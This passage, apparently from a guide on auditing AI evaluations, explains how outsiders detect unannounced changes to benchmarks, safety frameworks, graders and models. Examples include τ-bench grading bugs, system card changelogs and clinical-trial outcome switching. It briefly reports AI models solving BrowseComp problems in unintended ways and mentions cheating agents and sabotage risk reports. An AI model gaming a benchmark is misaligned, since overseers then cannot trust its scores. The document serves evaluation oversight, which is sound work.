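METR's latest revision raises this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new capability results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and judged none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse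 than people.

These additions make the assumptions behind every linking method less likely to hold. The longest tasks fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change. Open-ended tasks, such as designing an evaluation, also replace an automatic check with a person's judgment. A horizon that includes such tasks should join the old line only if several models have run on both suites and their horizons shifted by similar amounts. If models do worse mainly on tasks that need judgment, as Newsroom America reports, readers would learn more from two separate lines than from one linked line.

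One argument against declaring breaks too readily is that a publisher whose latest scores look bad could announce a new release and declare a break to avoid showing a decline. Another is that readers can no longer tell whether things are improving, which is what they most want to know. To guard against this, the evaluator can run the newest model on the old release one last time before retiring that release. The old series then ends with a current score, and the run can serve as the first part of a bridge if the evaluator later builds one.

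### Rating against the old target and the new one

An organisation may also change a target without changing the measurement. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, often deals with this. The bank and a government may agree on a project's targets and lower them halfway through, perhaps after a flood or a change of policy. If evaluators judged the project only by its original targets, they would penalise a sensible adjustment, but if they used only the revised ones, any failing project could improve its rating by lowering its targets shortly before the end.

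The bank's 2017 guidelines for completion reports require a split rating when a revision makes a project less ambitious. Evaluators rate the results of the whole project twice, once against the original targets and once against the revised ones, on a scale from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). They weight the first rating by the share of the money that the bank paid out before the revision and the second by the share paid out after it, then add the results and round to the nearest whole number. A project that only raises its targets generally gets one rating, against the new targets. The bank revises its guidelines from time to time, so the current edition may differ.

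Suppose a project aims to vaccinate 200,000 children, the target drops to 120,000 after the bank has paid out 30% of the loan, and the project reaches 118,000. Evaluators rate this 2 (unsatisfactory) against the original target and 5 (satisfactory) against the revised one. Each rating is weighted by the share of the loan paid out under its target, so the overall rating is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, which rounds to 4 (moderately satisfactory). If the target had dropped after 80% of the loan had been paid out, the revised target would have counted for less, and the overall rating would have been 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, which rounds to 3 (moderately unsatisfactory).

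An index of AI companies could use this method when a company weakens a commitment. Suppose a company has a strict safety pledge for nine months of the year and a weaker one for the last three. Reviewers could grade its conduct over the whole year against each pledge and weight the grades by time. If it got 1.0 against the old pledge and 3.0 against the new one on the four-point scale, its score would be 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 3.0 = 1.5. Months are a cruder weight than money, because a company might release its most dangerous model in the last three months. Weighting by the number of releases under each pledge would address this, as long as the publisher sets the rule before the cycle begins.

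The weighted average is much less suitable for a decision about a single model. Suppose a developer promised to release a model only if it gave violating replies to less than 1% of prompts, then raised the limit to 3%, and the model gives them to 2%. The model fails under the old limit and passes under the new one. Averaging the two verdicts would not help a buyer or regulator, because the model's replies are equally harmful no matter when the developer moved the limit. Both verdicts should appear side by side, with the date of the change.

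The World Bank can rate a project against both its old and new targets because the number of vaccinated children is the same under each. Likewise, anyone can check a violating rate of 2% against any limit if the prompts and the grader stayed the same. If the developer had also rewritten the prompts, it would need the model's rate on the old ones to show whether the model met the original promise.

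## Finding changes that were not announced

A change to a target in a published agreement is easy to see, but many changes to an evaluation are not announced, sometimes because nobody at the organisation has noticed them. An outsider judging a published series of results can look for them with checks that range from comparing two lists for ten minutes to running models for several days. The quick checks are often enough, but each one misses changes that a slower check would find.

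### Comparing lists and definitions

The simplest check is to put the indicator lists of two editions side by side and mark each indicator as unchanged, reworded, added or dropped. Indicators should be matched by definition, not by name, because different tests can have nearly the same name. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project hosted at Princeton University, compares AI agents on benchmarks made by others. Its leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* covers 50 tasks in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL's reliability page, *Benchmark*, uses the name "τ-bench (airline)" for only 26 of these tasks, because the other 24 have known faults such as wrong answer keys. Someone who matched the two pages by name would compare scores from different tests.

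A reader can also infer the number of items from the scores. A single run of 50 tasks can only produce an even percentage, and every accuracy on the leaderboard is even. A score of 53.8% would have to come from a different set, such as passing 14 of the 26 tasks.

Comparing the indicator lists from two runs usually won't reveal a new grader, scaffold or setting, because the lists rarely mention them. It also won't show whether people applied the same wording differently.

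### Comparing archived copies

Finding unannounced changes depends on someone having saved dated copies, because organisations often replace a document without leaving the old one online. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and records whether the developer announced each change. One threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, so a model that could be used this way but hasn't been would no longer cross the threshold. Few readers would notice this change without comparing the two versions.

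Deciding whether a developer announced a change takes some judgment. One developer dropped a rule that called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and introduced risk reports every three to six months. The coders first classed this as a silent change, then reconsidered because the developer had announced the new schedule in a post. However, the developer did not mention in the post that it had dropped the old rule.

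Comparing two copies can show what a company changed, but not why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) followed revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific. For example, xAI's revision of August 2025 left no commitment to external testing of safeguards. A company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules, so without a changelog outsiders can hardly tell whether it has weakened its safety practices or only adjusted the text.

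Automatic comparison can flag too many differences to read easily. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company documents, saved Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 on 8 July and again on 14 July. The two files had different hashes, and the service counted 251 modified sentences. Most of the edits it describes concerned spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and it found no apparent change to the safety findings. But it could not display a comparison of the two PDFs, so a reader who wanted to check would have to extract the text, remove the formatting and compare the rest, starting with the numbers.

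The Midas Project, an advocacy group, already records changes to AI companies' safety policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on it. The group wants stricter regulation, so it is best to use the dashboard to find changes and then read the documents themselves.

### Changelogs in system cards

With a good changelog, readers don't have to compare copies to find changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several corrected scores. One is for BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. In March 2026, an improved detector found three more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them as incorrect without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

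The entry gives both scores and the number of answers, so readers can check the arithmetic. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, marking nine answers as incorrect lowered the BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01%, so each answer is worth about 0.079 points. The same changelog corrects a second result, from several agents working together. The detector flagged 11 solutions, and five were still correct after a rerun without the leaks, so the score should have fallen by six answers, or 0.47 points. It fell by 0.55 points, from 82.62% to 82.07%, which is about seven answers. The one-answer discrepancy hardly affects the score, but readers can find it from the published figures and ask about it.

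Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent set-up for each model. Any other single-agent scores in the cards still depend on the old detector, so they are not strictly comparable with the corrected ones.

Changelogs can also record changes in wording. On 10 February, Anthropic changed a passage in the Opus 4.6 card about its promise to write sabotage risk reports. The passage had said the promise covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and it now says "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that this was the wording of its original commitment, which anyone can check in the Opus 4.5 card. The added word mattered a week later, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 without a full report, saying that the model did not advance the frontier in any way relevant to sabotage. Under the broader wording, readers could have asked whether Sonnet 4.6 was more capable than Opus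 4.5.

A correction can also affect a comparison without changing any score. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the changelog records a change in the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had tried to rerun the test from the original description would have applied a limit that the original run did not have.

An older model's scores should match across successive documents unless someone explains the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 contained incorrect numbers for the Claude Code Impossible Tasks test. Anthropic published the correct numbers on 5 August 2025 in an addendum about Opus 4.1, but did not correct the original card until 2 September. During those four weeks, a reader could have found the conflict by comparing the two documents.

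A changelog contains only the changes its publisher knows about and decides to list. Comparing saved copies can reveal others, because any difference the changelog omits is an unannounced change. This check is possible for Opus 4.6 because copies survive from before the changelog existed, from after its entries of 6 and 10 February, and from March.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers have more experience with this problem. A clinical trial measures one or more outcomes, such as deaths within a year. In outcome switching, researchers report only the outcomes with favorable results, or promote a minor outcome to the main one. To prevent this, researchers are supposed to register their outcomes publicly before the trial starts, so that anyone can later compare the registered list with the published one.

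Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared planned outcomes with reported outcomes for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial started or, if there was none, from the registry entry of that time. Then they searched the published report for each planned outcome. They counted declared changes as correct because they followed CONSORT, a reporting standard that all five journals officially endorsed, which allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change and give reasons.

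Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes, or 5.4 per trial, that were not identified as new.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published 16 out of 20, after an average of 150 days. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published as online comments all five letters it received, and the *BMJ* did the same with its two. The *BMJ* also formally corrected one trial.

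The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked the space to report every outcome, and that readers could compare the documents themselves. Goldacre and colleagues point out that each report had space for several unplanned outcomes, and that comparing the documents took their team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, which is a good reason to allow changes, but CONSORT already allows them.

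The *New England Journal* also told journalists that the team had made six errors on one trial. Goldacre and colleagues reject all six claims. They say that in one case the editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. They are defending their own work, but they posted every coding sheet online, and they know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

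The method needs a registered plan because a switch is a departure from what the researchers intended, and the published report alone doesn't show what they intended. Only 29 of the trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began. One trial had three different lists of outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol, so nobody could tell which was the plan.

If an AI evaluator has not registered a plan, outsiders can compare its report only with the previous one. They can see that an indicator has disappeared since last year, but they cannot tell whether the evaluator ran twelve indicators this year and published only the ten with the best results. Comparing a report with a registered plan reveals switched indicators, but it does not measure the effect of the switches. The COMPare team, for example, did not judge whether any of the switches it found in clinical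 trials would change how doctors treat patients.

### Reading the history of tasks and code

Public benchmarks often keep their tasks and grading code in a repository that records every edit, so an outsider can list exactly what changed between two releases. Measuring the effect of an edit requires applying both versions to the same saved runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) does this for τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark related to the one behind HAL's airline page. Liu re-graded public files under four versions of the software, and combined old and new code with old and new tasks to separate their effects. The paper is a recent single-author preprint, so its figures are less secure than those of an established study, though the scripts are public.

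| Re-grade | Notice to readers | What differed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks, release 1.0.1 | A warning that scores are not comparable | Grading code | 4 of 136 pairwise orderings reversed |
| Airline tasks, release 1.0.0 | A list of fixes, without a warning | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results flipped |
| Telecom tasks | None | The re-grading command misread four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

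The maintainers handled the banking change well. They warned readers, predicted that nearly all score changes would be increases, and published the leaderboard from before and after the change. Liu found no pass that became a fail. Still, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth, so a correct and well-documented repair can change a ranking.

For the airline tasks, the history shows which criteria the maintainers edited, but a reader would have had to guess that the edits made scores incomparable. Nearly 10% of the results changed, but they flipped in both directions and partly cancelled out in the totals, so the models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points. That was enough to reverse the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

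The telecom scores fell because of a bug in the re-grading command, which uses the agent's name to identify telecom runs that have no simulated customer. Four files came from an agent with a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, and every saved action that used those tools failed. The command printed a warning for each failure but still produced a score, in one case 0.17 where the original was 0.99. It correctly scored a similar file that had the expected agent name.

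Re-grading is therefore a new measurement, and it can go wrong. A simple safeguard is to re-grade a file whose official score is known. Liu's set-up gave Claude Opus 4.5 a pass rate of 24.74% on banking, the same as the official score.

A repository's history does not record changes made outside the repository, such as a vendor's update to a grader model. It is also of little help in finding faults caused by the interaction of two pieces of code that are each correct on their own.

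### Recomputing scores from public records

Liu's audit of HAL found faults of this kind using only public records. HAL posts encrypted archives of its runs and the means to decrypt them. Liu replayed the agents' saved actions through the benchmark without running an agent or calling a model. HAL mostly measures capability, but safety tests of agents use similar software.

HAL had run nine models on the airline tasks with two scaffolds, Tool-Calling, made for this benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose solution involves looking up or changing something in the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. This seemed to show that a general-purpose agent is less accurate than a specialised one.

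The cause was that the grader runs only when an episode formally finishes, which happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist sends one closing message and exits. Unless it has already transferred the customer, the episode usually stays open, because the simulated customer seldom answers that message with the stop signal. The grader then never runs, and the software saves the episode as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

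When Liu graded the remaining episodes under the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which eliminated the 13-point gap. Tool-Calling's scores barely changed. Across the 27 runs of the two scaffolds, the ranking reversed for 48 of the 351 pairs of runs.

The tie is an average over all nine models, and the Generalist still trails on seven of them, compared with eight before. Most of the gain comes from tasks where the agent should leave the database unchanged, and on those the rule passes an agent that did nothing. Tool-Calling benefits from the same leniency, so the comparison is fair, but the 13-point rise is weaker evidence of ability than it appears. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%.

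The same fault could be more dangerous in a safety test. If the software recorded an ungraded run as having no violations, an agent could look safe because nobody had graded the run.

Some of HAL's costs were also wrong. When one piece of software calls another to reach a model, the log contains two entries for the same reply, and HAL counted both. Of 134 runs with logs, HAL listed exactly double the true cost for 70 and the correct cost for 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. Doubling every cost would have kept the agents in the same order, but doubling only some makes the affected agents look like worse value compared with the rest.

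The benchmark also wrongly saved the grader's actions in the same list as the agent's. The grader performs the reference solution to work out the correct final state of the database. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct solution. Anyone who recomputed a score from these lists without comparing them with the raw logs could credit the agent with the grader's work.

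Liu reported the three HAL problems on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them, and HAL added notes to its pages. The notes say that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and that users should remove the grader's actions from the records. As of 3 November the published numbers and archives had not changed, and the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied to the separate report about their re-grading command.

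HAL's reply is strong evidence that the errors are real, but it doesn't confirm every figure, because Liu corrected the numbers in November, after HAL had replied. Liu's first analysis had overlooked 73 graded Generalist episodes.

On an earlier copy of the airline page, every row has a mark showing that HAL's team had reproduced the result. Rerunning the same code repeats the same error, so reproducing the results could not have exposed the missing grades. Liu suggests publishing the share of graded episodes beside each score. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would at least have asked why the other episodes were not graded.

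Recomputing can also correct an author's own claims. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested a system that halts a chain of AI agents when one passes faulty data to the next. The first version of the preprint reported gains on all six workflows. Elina then found that three of the scoring programs gave full marks for any early halt, even a false alarm. She re-scored every saved transcript without new model calls and found that 35 of the 94 halts were false alarms. If these count as failed work, the system did worse than no system on four of the six workflows. The revised preprint shows the old and new figures in one table.

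Recomputing scores does not reveal errors in the scoring rule. Liu applied the benchmark's criteria without changing them, including any wrong answers among the 24 faulty airline tasks.

### A paired test on unchanged items

Suppose an evaluator publishes a verdict for every item, and the same chatbot answered the same 200 items in January and July. It handled 180 of them safely in January and 168 in July, a fall from 90% to 84%.

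| | Safe in July | Unsafe in July |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in January | 160 | 20 |
| Unsafe in January | 8 | 12 |

As when two models face the same items, McNemar's test uses only the items whose verdicts differ. Here 20 got worse and 8 got better. If nothing had changed, each of these items would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.6% of the time, so something probably did change.

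Pairing the items reduces the margin of error on the 6-point fall from 6.6 points with two separate sets to about 5.1. Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the 28 changed verdicts are not suspicious in themselves, and only the imbalance between the two directions of change matters. Across 30 chatbots, the test should produce about one result like this by chance.

The test shows that something changed, but not what. Since the items stayed the same, the cause must be the grader, the testing software, the settings or the chatbot. If the evaluator saved the January replies, the next step is to regrade them with the July grader. If it passes 170 of them instead of 180, the stricter grader accounts for 10 of the 12 lost passes, and the other two could easily be noise. If it still passes 180, the replies got worse.

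To find out why, the outsider can rerun an anchor model, ideally an open-weight model that they have stored and can run on their own computers with the old settings. If the anchor also does worse than in January, the testing software has probably changed. If the anchor's results are steady, the chatbot is more likely to have changed.

This check takes the most resources, since it requires the items, the software and enough computing power. Only the evaluator can run it on a private test set. It can also miss a change that doesn't affect the anchor. For example, an anchor that never cheats can't reveal a new rule about cheating. Similarly, an agent on HAL's Tool-Calling scaffold would not have exposed the missing grades, because the grader scored nearly all of its episodes.

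### A new model behind an old name

A developer can change a model and keep its name. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results, but no public mechanism links those results to the model users reach. Google's cloud service, for example, offers model names that always point to the latest stable version. A tester who uses such a name in January and July may test two different models without changing any code.

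In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on a new model. The higher score doesn't prove this, because letting the same model reason for longer can also raise scores.

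Outsiders can test a model for unannounced changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same on two dates. The possible changes it lists include further training, compression and a new system prompt. *You've Changed* (2025) collects large samples of text from the same prompts on different dates, then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the samples could have come from the same model.

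A much cheaper method is to request a single token (a word or part of a word) and record the probabilities the model assigned to it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) puts the cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The study checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

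Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts such a model can alter how it runs, but the weights on a user's own disk don't change. This is a good reason to run an anchor on one's own computers.

A change in these probabilities doesn't show whether the model became more or less safe. To find out, one has to repeat a test of behaviour. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly tested what OpenAI and DeepSeek models refuse to write on more than 400 social issues. They found that the repeated tests could detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced.

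All these methods need a measurement from before the change. Someone who begins monitoring today can't find out whether the model changed last spring, so it is worth saving a few quick measurements of every model when it is first tested.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The total moves, but the indicators common to both editions don't | The publisher added or removed indicators | Recompute both totals from the common indicators |
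| A score is impossible for the stated number of items | A different item set, or missing runs | Ask how many items and runs the score covers |
| An indicator is missing from the latest report | The evaluator retired it, or left out a bad result | Compare the report with a registered plan |
| An old model has different scores in two documents | A correction, a new grader or new settings | Read both changelogs and compare archived copies |
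| Most models move in the same direction on the same date | A new grader, rubric or formula | Re-grade saved replies with both versions |
| One model moves on unchanged items and the others don't | An updated model, filter or system prompt | Compare with earlier measurements of the model, then rerun an anchor |
| One scaffold does much worse with nearly every model | The grader skipped some runs | Count the graded runs |
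| Some costs are exactly double those in the logs | The software counted the same call twice | Add up only the top-level calls |
| A score collapses after a re-grade | The new grader can't read the old files | Re-grade a file whose score is known |
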